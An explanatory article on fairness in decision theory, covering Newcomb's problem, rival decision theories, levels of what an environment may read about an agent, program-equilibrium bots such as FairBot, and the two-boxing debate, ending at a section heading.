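# Fair environments in decision theory: what an environment may depend on

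## What makes a decision problem fair

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. Decision theorists test rules for choosing on decision problems, which are small invented situations with fixed options and payoffs, and compare how much agents following each rule earn. They call a problem fair when an agent's payoff depends on what the agent does or would do, and not on how it reaches its decisions. If two agents would act the same way in every situation and one still earns less, the difference is not evidence about the quality of their choices.

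Anyone who writes down a decision problem has to decide what its payoffs may depend on. This is harder than it looks, because a payoff could depend on the agent's visible acts, its internal workings, or any of several layers between them.

### Agents, environments and policies

A program faces a lamp and two buttons. The lamp shows red or green, each half of the time, and the program then presses left or right. Left earns $10 when the lamp is green, right earns $10 when it is red, and any other press earns nothing. The program is the agent, the lamp's colour is its observation, and the press is its action. The environment is everything outside the agent that takes in its actions and returns observations and payoffs. Here, that is the lamp, the buttons and the payout rule.

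A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might receive. With two lamp colours and two buttons, there are four policies. "Left on green, right on red" earns $10 a round, pressing the same button every time averages $5, and the reversed rule earns nothing. A policy also specifies an action for the colour the lamp does not show in a given round. That action does not affect the round's payoff here, but in some environments it does.

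Two programs can have the same policy but different decision procedures (the methods by which they arrive at their actions). One might look up the colour in a table with two entries, while another calculates the expected payoff of each button and presses the better one. Source code, the literal text of the program, distinguishes between programs even more finely. Renaming a variable in the second program changes its source code but not its decision procedure or policy.

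Suppose the payout rule also includes a $10 fine each round for any program that contains a lookup table. The table program now earns $0 a round and the calculating program still earns $10, though nobody who watched only the lamp and the buttons could tell them apart. Fairness always depends on what the environment may read. A fair environment gives equal expected payoffs to any two agents that are alike in that respect. The fine therefore makes the environment unfair if it may read only policies, since the two programs have the same policy, but not if it may read source code, which differs between them.

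### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument about fairness grew out of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The environment also contains a predictor, which acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in box B if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time, and it has already acted and left when the agent chooses.

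The averages are easy to work out:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The case for two-boxing treats the contents of box B as fixed, since nothing the agent does now can change them. If the box is full, taking both brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better either way. Both this calculation and the one for one-boxing are correct. The case for one-boxing compares kinds of agent, while the case for two-boxing compares acts after the boxes are filled, and the dispute is over which comparison should guide a choice.

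One-boxers come out ahead even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. With accuracy p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers do better whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

### Four decision theories

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing, and an agent that follows one uses it as its decision procedure.

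Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the action cannot causally affect. This includes the contents of box B, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent performs that action. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, so an EDT agent one-boxes.

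Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that gives the best results when everything that computes the function returns it. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor uses a model of the agent's decision function. An FDT agent therefore reasons that if its function outputs "one-box", the predictor will have filled the opaque box, so it one-boxes.

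Updateless decision theory (UDT), which goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends the policy with the highest expected payoff under the beliefs the agent held before it observed anything. The agent follows that policy whatever it observes. It one-boxes because one-boxing averages $990,000.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, and they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, so refraining does not remove it.

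### Why no agent does best everywhere

No decision theory can earn the most in every environment, as the Alphabetical Box from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) shows. In the mild version, an opaque box A contains $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor expects the agent to choose by alphabetical order. Suppose box B holds $2,000 and the predictor is infallible.

The alphabetical agent takes box A because A comes before B, and gets $1 million. An agent that weighs consequences works out that its own box A is empty, so it takes box B and gets $2,000. Copying the alphabetical agent's choice would not help it, because it would be taking box A for the money rather than for the alphabetical order, and the box would still be empty.

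Under the reverse rule, box A is full only for agents that weigh consequences, so the alphabetical agent gets an empty box and the other agent gets the million. Doing best in the first environment requires choosing alphabetically, which rules out doing best in the second. The same method works against any decision procedure, since an environment can pay a million to every agent that does not use that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to their own theory too.

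Nobody takes the Alphabetical Box as a reason to choose alphabetically in general, since an agent that did so would take an envelope marked "hundred dollars" over one marked "thousand dollars". In a harsher version, a superintelligence that can monitor thoughts will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks its box alphabetically. Yudkowsky grants that an agent able to edit its own source code should rewrite itself to choose alphabetically for that one hour. But he denies that this shows a defect in weighing consequences, because the problem's designer rigged it to favour one procedure. Earnings can count as evidence about rationality only if there is a rule for identifying and excluding rigged problems.

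### Payoffs that depend only on the decision

The blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008) allows payoffs to depend on an agent's predicted decision, but not on how the agent reaches it. Newcomb's predictor "doesn't care whether or not you follow some particular ritual of cognition". An agent gets the million for one-boxing whether it used EDT, used FDT or chose "one-box" because it comes before "two-box" in the dictionary. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair by this test, unlike the Alphabetical Box, where the payoff depends on how the agent decides. Defenders of two-boxing reply that Newcomb's problem still rewards irrationality.

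In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky counts a problem as fair if an agent's doing worse than others on it reflects badly on that agent's rationality. The shortfall must be systematic and the agent must foresee it, so a single stroke of bad luck does not count. This explains why anyone would want fair problems, but not how to recognise one. For that, he settles on "decision-determination", the condition that all agents that make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced the decision.

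A record of past results cannot establish that a decision problem is fair. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Nearly everyone has taken vaccine A and been sick for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were sick for a month. The payoff seems to depend only on the choice of vaccine. But carriers of a second genotype would be sick for only a day on vaccine B, and by coincidence none of them has ever taken it. The fairness condition therefore has to apply to the steps by which the environment determines the payoff. No step may refer to any property of the agent except what it chooses at a decision it actually faces somewhere in the problem.

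Newcomb's problem meets the condition. At 7 a.m. the predictor fills box B according to what the agent is going to choose, and at 8 a.m. the agent's choice determines which boxes it takes. Both steps depend on the agent's choice and on nothing else about the agent. The problem remains fair if the predictor is imperfect. A predictor with 99% accuracy will sometimes pay two one-boxers differently, but it gives both the same lottery, which is why fairness is defined in terms of expected payoffs.

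It is less clear how much the word "decision" covers. In a footnote to his original article, Nozick had the predictor leave box B empty whenever it foresees that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. Without that rule, and with a predictor that forecasts coin flips as well as anything else, a coin-flipper averages half of $990,000 plus half of $11,000, or $500,500. With the rule, box B is always empty and the coin-flipper averages $500. Yudkowsky counts the rule as a breach of fairness, since an agent that takes box B on the toss of a coin does worse than one that takes it after reasoning. But one could just as well say that a 50% chance of one-boxing is the coin-flipper's decision, in which case the rule depends only on what the agent decides. The informal definition does not settle this.

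Yudkowsky also describes a narrower class, action-determined problems, whose mechanisms depend only on actions the agent has already taken. This class includes the lamp and buttons but not Newcomb's problem, where the predictor moves before the agent. He argues that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. On the wider class, the best performer is an agent that calculates what each possible decision would give whoever makes it and picks the decision with the highest payoff, which in Newcomb's problem means one-boxing. Counting only action-determined problems as fair therefore largely decides in favor of CDT.

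Yudkowsky argues for the wider class with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver comes across a traveller stranded in the desert. In Yudkowsky's telling, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the driver will stop only for someone who will pay $100 once they reach safety. A traveller who would refuse to pay at that point is left in the desert. The driver has no view on how anyone ought to reason and just wants to end up $80 ahead. People predict one another's behaviour all the time, so it would be odd to test a theory of choice only in situations where nobody does. Yudkowsky concedes that the real-life version is not purely decision-determined, because how people reason may affect how readily they blush. A driver who judges by blushing is responding partly to how the traveller reasons, as well as to what the traveller will decide, and most predictors outside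 thought experiments probably do the same.

The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares has a shorter definition, which calls a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. The requirement of accurate beliefs is new. If an agent believes that the predictor is 99% accurate when it is really tossing a coin, one-boxing costs the agent $1,000 on average, through no fault of its own. The words "at hand" exclude, for instance, a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, because that payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem.

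Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT on fair problems, where the payoff depends only on the agent's action. They also hope for a theory that matches or beats every rival on fair problems, if someone can define fairness precisely. A footnote in their paper shows why a precise definition is needed. An environment could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish everyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff would still depend only on the action, but the FDT agent would lose every time.

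Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, builds a version of this trap for every decision theory X. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this and may take only one box. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and an agent that does the opposite gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and an agent that does the opposite gets $1,000. Either way, X's followers get $1,000 less than an agent that does the opposite, although the boxes hold the same sums for every agent and nobody checks which theory the agent follows.

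Yudkowsky and Soares regard such cases as intuitively unfair. They suggest comparing an FDT agent's result on "act differently from the FDT agent" with a CDT agent's result on "act differently from the CDT agent", but admit that they know no general way to construct the matching problem. The informal definition excludes the Alphabetical Box, but the class of problems it leaves is still too broad to guarantee that some theory comes first.

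### What a problem's author has to settle

A definition of fairness specifies which facts about the agent the environment may depend on. These may be limited to the actions it has taken, or extend to its policy, the probabilities with which it acts, its decision procedure, or its source code. A more permissive definition covers more situations, including those with blushing travellers, but requires the environment to treat fewer pairs of agents alike. If the environment may depend on source code, even the Alphabetical Box counts as fair, and the definition no longer excludes any problem.

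A definition of fairness must also specify which observations the environment may show the agent and which hypothetical observations may affect the payoff. One of the programs in Dai's post gives the agent $100 and then tosses a coin. On heads, the environment asks for the $100. On tails, it pays $10,000 if a predictor forecasts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would pay averages $5,050 and an agent that would refuse averages $100. On tails, the payoff depends on how the agent would have answered a request it never received. An environment that reads the agent's policy can use that answer, since a policy specifies a response to every observation. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky accordingly takes the fair problems for updateless agents to be those where payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour given any kind of sense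 input. A narrower definition would have to specify which hypothetical observations to exclude.

Whether an environment is fair also depends on which operations count as internal to the agent. Dai's agent receives all its memories and sensory data in one input string, so for that agent a memory is an input, like the colour of a lamp. If memory is instead placed inside the agent, an environment that rewards the agent according to what it remembers depends on the agent's inner workings. Calculation raises the same difficulty. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions an agent that might overheat in an environment where some actions take more computation than others. Suppose the two lamp programs ran on hardware like that. The one that calculates would burn out while the one with the table stayed cool, even though both had the same policy and had made the same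 presses up to that moment. If calculating is only a way of reaching a decision, the environment has punished the program for its decision procedure, but if calculating counts as one of the things the agent does, the environment has punished the program for what it chose to do.

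## Deciding what the environment may read about the agent

A decision problem written as a computer program needs a function that returns the payoff, and the payoff can depend only on that function's arguments. If the arguments are the lamp's colour and the button the agent presses, nothing else about the agent can affect the payoff, whereas including the agent's source code lets the payoff depend on almost anything about the agent.

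The five levels of dependence differ in what the environment may take as arguments. From least to most permissive, these are the agent's actions, its policy, the probabilities with which it acts, its decision procedure (which the environment can only query), and its source code.

### The equal-payoff test

Write L(A) for everything that an environment at level L may read about agent A. The environment is fair at that level if, for every pair of agents A and B:

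L(A) = L(B) implies that A and B have the same expected payoff.

A program's source code determines its answers to every query, which determine its action probabilities, and so on down to its actions. An environment that passes the test at one level therefore also passes at every more permissive level, so the strictest level it passes is the useful one to report.

One failing pair of agents is enough to show that an environment is unfair, but passing pairs can't prove that it is fair, because an untested pair might still fail. To show that it is fair, we can check which arguments the environment function takes, since a function that never receives the agent's source code cannot vary with it.

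A function may also receive an input without using it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that scans Carl's brain, works out that he follows causal decision theory and punishes him for it. They agree that this is unfair to Carl. If the predictor used the same scan only to forecast which boxes Carl will take, the problem would be as fair as Newcomb's problem. The level depends on what changes the payoff, regardless of how much the predictor examined to make its forecast.

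### Actions

At the strictest level, the signature is payoff(observation, action), or payoff(history) if there are several rounds, where the history lists every observation and action so far. The lamp and buttons and a game of patience with a shuffled deck are both examples. Most reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, uses environments of this kind. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action.

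At this level, an agent can take its situation as given and compare the effects of its available actions. CDT does this, which is why no agent can beat it here, as Yudkowsky found.

### Policies

The next signature is payoff(observation, action, policy). Suppose that before the lamp lights up, a predictor forecasts which button a program would press for each colour, and adds $4 if the buttons differ. On a green round, a program that presses left on green and right on red makes the same press as a program that always presses left, but the first gets $14 and the second gets $10. This environment fails the test for actions but passes the test for policies, because the bonus depends only on what the program would press for each colour.

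Authors sometimes use a smaller signature, in which the predictor forecasts only the action the agent will actually take. This fails when the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Suppose the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the agent to one-box, and the agent's policy is to one-box if and only if the million is missing. Any forecast the predictor makes will be wrong, so the problem cannot include both that agent and an accurate predictor.

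One response is to ban agents with such policies. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend changing the environment. Accurate forecasts, they argue, should depend on the agent's decision rule, and never on the decision itself. In their version the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if the answer is "one-box". Every policy then has a well-defined result. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time and the usual sums, the averages are:

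| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

The policy in the third row is the awkward one. An agent following it nearly always finds an empty box and leaves with nothing, and the predictor is still right 99% of the time about what it was meant to predict.

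The action for a full box matters most here, but agents in the bottom two rows hardly ever see a full box. An agent built for this level therefore has to choose a whole policy, including actions for observations it may never receive. Some proofs that an agent will not rewrite itself rely on the assumption of Policy Fairness, which is a condition at this level.

### Action probabilities

Some agents toss coins. The signature becomes payoff(observation, action, probabilities), where the last argument gives the chance of each action at each observation.

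Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learning in environments with this signature. Their motivating example is self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers could not tell which to expect, and careful days would probably look better. But once a careful model is common, other drivers learn that it gives way and start cutting it off. Its journeys then get longer mainly because of how it usually drives, rather than how it drives that day.

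Their version of Newcomb's problem has small stakes. Let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The opaque box holds 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box holds 5. One-boxing averages 10q and two-boxing averages 10q + 5, so for any fixed policy two-boxing brings 5 more. The policy as a whole averages

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

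In another of their examples, Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if Death goes to the same city. Survival is worth 10. If the agent stays with probability q, Death independently goes to Damascus with probability q, and the agent averages 20q(1 − q). That average is 0 if the agent is certain to choose one city and 5 if it tosses a fair coin.

Tossing a coin could not help at the policy level. There, a coin-tossing agent counts as whichever policy its coins turn out to give, and the predictor foresees the coins. The agent's average can then never exceed that of the best policy in the mixture, and in Damascus it would be 0. (For the levels to nest properly, the agent must also toss a separate coin for each observation.)

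Whether Nozick's rule about coin-flippers is fair therefore depends on what the environment may read about the agent. Yudkowsky's complaint about the rule is right at the policy level, because a coin-tosser whose coin comes up "one-box" finds box B empty, while an agent that one-boxes after reasoning averages $990,000. The defence of the rule is right at the level of action probabilities, because every agent that one-boxes half the time gets the same average payoff.

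Learning algorithms that work well at the action level can do badly here. Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be the best available given the policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only "always two-box" is ratifiable, so a learner that keeps exploring and settles on a policy gets 5 when it could have had 10.

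In Death in Damascus, a learner can settle only on choosing each city half the time. A learner that almost always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do this, so it never settles. Learners that shift their probabilities more gradually did better in experiments. In a lopsided version where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, they reliably found the best policy, fleeing to Aleppo two times in three, if the experimenters reduced the randomness slowly enough.

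An author working at this level should also avoid payoffs that jump at particular probabilities. Suppose the lamp environment pays $10 for the correct press but fines a program $3 a round if its press is certain in advance. A program that presses the correct button with probability p averages $10p when p is strictly between 0 and 1, and $7 when p is exactly 1. A p of 0.99 gives $9.90 and a p of 0.999 gives $9.99. For every program there is a better one, so no best policy exists.

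Bell and colleagues mostly assume that payoffs vary smoothly with the probabilities, which guarantees a best policy. They think this is realistic because even an environment that holds the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it and have to estimate them by running the agent many times. If the lamp environment ran the program 100 times on one colour and charged the fine only when all 100 presses agreed, the average payoff would be very nearly 10p − 3p¹⁰⁰ dollars, which peaks at about $9.57 when p ≈ 0.966.

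### Answers to queries

A policy specifies how an agent responds to each observation in one problem. A decision procedure can also handle other problems, with other beliefs and options, and an environment could depend on what the procedure would do in those problems.

Demski's *Coherent Care* defines decision problems at this level. A decision-point is a subjective state (the agent's beliefs and preferences) together with a set of available actions. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem is a function, possibly random, from a decision procedure to a world, which is a record of what happened. The problem can call the procedure on many decision-points, but it cannot read the procedure's source code. To compare agents, an author must also assign a payoff to the outcome.

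In this form, Transparent Newcomb is a short program that first calls the decision procedure on the decision-point where the large box is full. If the answer is to leave the small box, the program fills the large box. It then calls the procedure again on the actual state of the boxes, carries out the answer and returns the result.

Demski contrasts this with a view of decision theory as the study of good advice, on which a decision problem is a single decision-point, such as someone standing in front of a full box and wanting to know what to do. That description omits how the box came to be full. Demski argues that a description that includes this history is better for someone designing an agent, because the designer can use it to put any given procedure into the situation and work out what follows. It also exposes what Demski calls miscalibrated problems, which give an agent false beliefs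 about its own situation.

Demski uses "decision procedure" to mean only the function from decision-points to actions. Two methods that give the same action at every decision-point compute the same function, and the environment can't tell them apart by querying because a call returns only an action. If a call also returned the running time, it would reveal something about the method, and running time matters a good deal when a predictor has limited computing power.

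This level is permissive enough that an environment could pay the two lamp programs differently, even though they have the same policy. The environment could call each program on a decision-point where the lamp is green but the agent believes that the payouts have switched, so that pressing right pays on green. The calculating program would press right. The table program would still press left, because its table has entries for colours and none for beliefs. An environment that based their pay on this difference would pass the test, even though the payouts never switch.

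Yudkowsky and Soares would object, since their definition covers only behaviour in the problem at hand. An author who agrees can keep Demski's definition but limit the environment's calls to the agent. Demski suggests having the agent act only on its current observation and requiring every call to use an observation from the problem itself. The environment then comes close to depending only on the agent's policy.

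### Source code

At the last level, the signature is payoff(source code), and the payoff may depend on any feature of the source code. The Alphabetical Box and the fine for programs that contain a lookup table are both at this level.

A less contrived case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, and that a lone defector gets $3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. Now suppose a program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies would earn $2 each, but if someone added a blank line to one of them, both would defect and earn $1 each. For the programmer who added the line, the opponent is an environment that depends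 directly on source code.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about what can be proved, to construct programs that avoid this fragility. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this is not obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can verify that reasoning, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, with or without the blank line. FairBot also never cooperates with a program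 that defects against it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

An opponent like FairBot reads source code but responds almost entirely to behaviour. The exception is that a program might cooperate for reasons too obscure for FairBot's proof search to verify. FairBot would defect against that program while cooperating with one that makes the same moves in a way it can verify.

### One pair of programs at every level

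The two lamp programs can now go through all five levels. Each earns $10 a round before any bonus or fine.

| What the rule reads | Payout rule | Table program | Calculating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | $10 for the correct press | $10 | $10 |
| Policy | $10, plus $4 if the two colours get different presses | $14 | $14 |
| Action probabilities | $10, minus $3 if the press is certain | $7 | $7 |
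| Answers to queries | $10, plus $5 if the program would change its press on learning that the payouts had switched | $10 | $15 |
| Source code | $10, minus $10 if the program contains a lookup table | $0 | $10 |

The programs have the same actions, policy and action probabilities, so a fair environment at any of the first three levels must give them equal rewards. They differ in their answers to queries, so the last two rows don't violate fairness at their own levels. But if an author had promised an environment that depends only on policies, either row would show that the promise was false.

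A new problem can be checked the same way, by running two programs that are alike at the level the author has declared but differ at the next one. If the author has allowed queries, the two could be the calculating program and a copy of it with one variable renamed.

A problem that passes the test can still be hard. An environment that is fair at the action level amounts to a fixed list of payoffs, one for each action, but the agent may be unable to work out the list, as in Skalse's trap. A partial remedy exists for UDT agents that choose by searching for proofs: for any problem that provably passes the test, adding certain true statements about the payoffs to the agent's axioms lets it find the best action. Different problems need different additions, so this does not produce a single agent that does best on all of them.

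### Action theory, policy theory and agent theory

Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* divides theories of rational choice similarly. Action theory is about which action is best, assuming the decision-maker is separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is about which policy is best when some facts about the policy may affect the environment directly. Agent theory is about which agent is best to build, given that the agent is a physical part of the world and must run on a particular machine. Roughly, action theory covers the first level of dependence, policy theory covers the next two and perhaps queries, and agent theory covers source code and hardware.

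This makes the dispute between CDT and EDT look silly to Wyeth, because CDT answers the first question and EDT sometimes answers the second. He also thinks the first question has been by far the more useful. Action theory underlies much of economics and all of reinforcement learning, and it arguably has a general solution in AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment. Policy theory has no agreed general solution, and Wyeth knows of no useful industrial application of it. Its defenders point out that people can partly read one another's policies, as when someone can tell that their spouse is unfaithful, but he doubts this is enough to make people give up CDT.

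He thinks agent theory does worse. It has no general formal theory, and the best thing to build depends on details of the universe one is in. If the world is about to flood, for example, it might be a boat.

Wyeth also asks why the environment can see the policy but not the program, which anyone who stops at the policy level should be able to answer. Bell and colleagues' example of self-driving cars suggests an answer. Other drivers learn how a model behaves by meeting it on the road or reading about it, and very few ever see its code. Through the model's reputation, they learn about its policy but little about its program. The same example counts somewhat against Wyeth's doubts about usefulness, since Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid cars in real traffic. The example is modest, though, and they expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike.

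How the environment obtains the policy can matter too. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent. A CDT agent that cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation might give each a probability of one half. One-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, and two-boxing gains $1,000 if it is real. As long as the agent cares about the real agent's money, the expected gain is $500,000 from one-boxing and $500 from two-boxing. Wyeth says he would one-box for this reason, but would two-box if he knew he was not in a simulation. He would not have this reason to one-box if the predictor read his neurons directly, although both predictors would pay out on the same policy. So some agents may need to know how an environment works even when it is fair at the policy level.

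### Games with several agents

So far the environment has been a mechanism with a payout rule. When the environment contains other agents, their choices affect the payoff, so the test has to cover what those choices depend on.

A game is a fair environment if its payout rule is a function, possibly random, from everyone's actions to everyone's payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition, but the opponent can still be unfair. For example, BlueEyedBot acts like FairBot toward blue-eyed opponents and defects against everyone else. Suppose two players both run FairBot's rule, but one has blue eyes and the other has brown eyes. The blue-eyed player and BlueEyedBot cooperate and get $2 each. The brown-eyed player follows the same rule but finds no proof that BlueEyedBot will cooperate, so that player and BlueEyedBot both defect and get $1 each.

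A definition could exclude BlueEyedBot by requiring opponents to respond only to predicted actions, but this doesn't specify which games the predictions may be about. Limiting them to the current game would rule out PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. Excluding PrudentBot because this condition refers to another game seems wrong, since that game is an ordinary one.

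If an environment may depend on predictions about any game, though, eye colour can still affect the payoffs. MetaBlueEyedBot tries to cooperate only with players that would predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. The blue-eyed player would, so it gets $2, and the brown-eyed player would not, so it gets $1. This game is unfair in the same way as the first, even though MetaBlueEyedBot responds only to predicted actions.

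The natural repair is to call an agent fair if its action probabilities depend only on its beliefs about how a finite number of fair environments would turn out, where any agent in those environments that does not appear in the original game must also be fair. A fair problem is then a fair environment with one designated player and only fair agents in the other places. MetaBlueEyedBot appears not to be fair under this definition, since its choice depends on a game against BlueEyedBot, which is not fair.

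This defines fair agents in terms of fair agents, so it needs a base case. One option is to give each agent a rank, the largest number of environments it reasons about when making a decision, and to require every outside agent it consults to have a lower rank. The chain of definitions then ends after finitely many steps. But the requirement may be too strict. Suppose P judges its opponents by how they would play against Q, and Q judges its opponents by how they would play against P. When P meets a third player, Q is an outside agent and must rank below P, but when Q meets that player, P must rank below Q. Both can't be true, so the definition excludes the pair, even though each agent's play may be well defined.

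The definition has another gap because it allows arbitrary beliefs. An agent could expect brown-eyed players to defect, and would then treat them as BlueEyedBot does while still satisfying the definition. Ruling this out requires some standard for reasonable beliefs, and even that might not exclude every relative of MetaBlueEyedBot. The agents that Barasz and colleagues studied avoid these difficulties because they are built to refer only to what they can prove about one another's actions. For an author who needs a guarantee, choosing opponents from a family like that is safer than testing arbitrary ones against a general definition.

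### Whether to exclude unfair problems at all

Some decision theorists think the effort to define fair problems is misplaced. They argue that an agent has to cope with whatever it observes, whether or not the observation came from a fair problem. Telling an agent that it is in a thought experiment does not change what it had reason to expect beforehand. These theorists consider a problem worth studying if it captures some aspect of a real one, and they think the aim should be a decision theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually meet.

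Real problems often depend on how agents decide. People trust a colleague who cooperates after thinking about it, but they would not trust a rock with "cooperate" painted on it in the same way. Some would also treat two agents differently if only one were conscious, even if both acted identically.

Policies can capture part of the difference between the colleague and the rock. If the other player's behaviour is given as an observation, the colleague's policy is to defect against known defectors and the rock's is to cooperate with everyone, so an environment may treat them differently. But if the colleague has built-in knowledge of who the other player is, both policies are just to cooperate, even though the reasons differ.

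Another objection is that excluding problems is premature. If one theory does well on fair problems and another does well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the appropriate theory. That might work when the environment responds only to the final choice, but it fails in the Alphabetical Box, where imitating the alphabetical agent does not fill the box.

The reply to the objectors is that a definition of fairness limits the scope of tests and theorems, and doesn't describe what the world contains. Without some limit, nobody could prove that agents following theory A always earn at least as much as agents following theory B, because someone could always rig an environment against A. Someone who expects an agent to meet opponents that read its code should still test it against such opponents. If it does badly against them but well in environments that depend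 only on its policy, the code may need changing even though there is nothing wrong with the policy.

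## Checking that every agent faces the same problem

Newcomb's problem passes the equal-payoff test at the policy level, and one-boxers earn far more in it than two-boxers. Causal decision theorists accept both facts but still recommend taking both boxes. They object that the two groups never had the same options, because one-boxers nearly always find a full box B and two-boxers nearly always find an empty one.

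### Rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he never turned down a million, because there was none to be had when he chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made a similar point in 1978, that a good enough predictor who rewards people for being irrational will make irrational people rich.

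Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, makes the disagreement exact in a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Their transparent box holds $10,000 and their predictor is right 90% of the time. The averages are:

| | Box B full 90% of the time, as for one-boxers | Box B full 10% of the time, as for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-box | $910,000 | $110,000 |

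Erica compares her expected $900,000 with Chloe's expected $110,000. Chloe thinks a fair comparison includes only people who face a full box equally often. That limits the comparison to a single column, and in each column two-boxing pays $10,000 more.

The $100,000 in the table is the figure for a one-boxer whose choice the predictor gets wrong nine times in ten, and the game show has no such contestants. Chloe can reply that she is asking what someone could have done with the boxes in front of them, not describing a contestant.

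Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, objects to Chloe's defence on different grounds. In a Frankfurt case, somebody stands ready to make a person act in a certain way but never has to step in, because the person acts that way anyway. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them can't also defend two-boxing by appealing to a lack of opportunity.

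Lewis wondered whether both sides could at least accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that, whatever rationality is, a predictor could choose to reward its opposite. He found that this fails for EDT. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice EDT condemns. The transparent box holds $1,000. Let a be the probability of the million given one-boxing and b the probability given two-boxing.

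- EDT condemns one-boxing if a < b + 0.001. The predictor then rewards one-boxing, so a is near 1 and b near 0, which contradicts the inequality.
- EDT condemns two-boxing if a > b + 0.001. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, so a is near 0 and b near 1, which is again a contradiction.
- EDT condemns neither if a = b + 0.001. The predictor then never leaves a million, so a and b are both near 0, and a can't exceed b by 0.001.

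The problem is impossible because announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice the one EDT recommends. Lewis regretfully called the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently dismiss the fact that one-boxers end up richer and one-boxers can consistently count it in their favor.

### A case where EDT agents end up poorer
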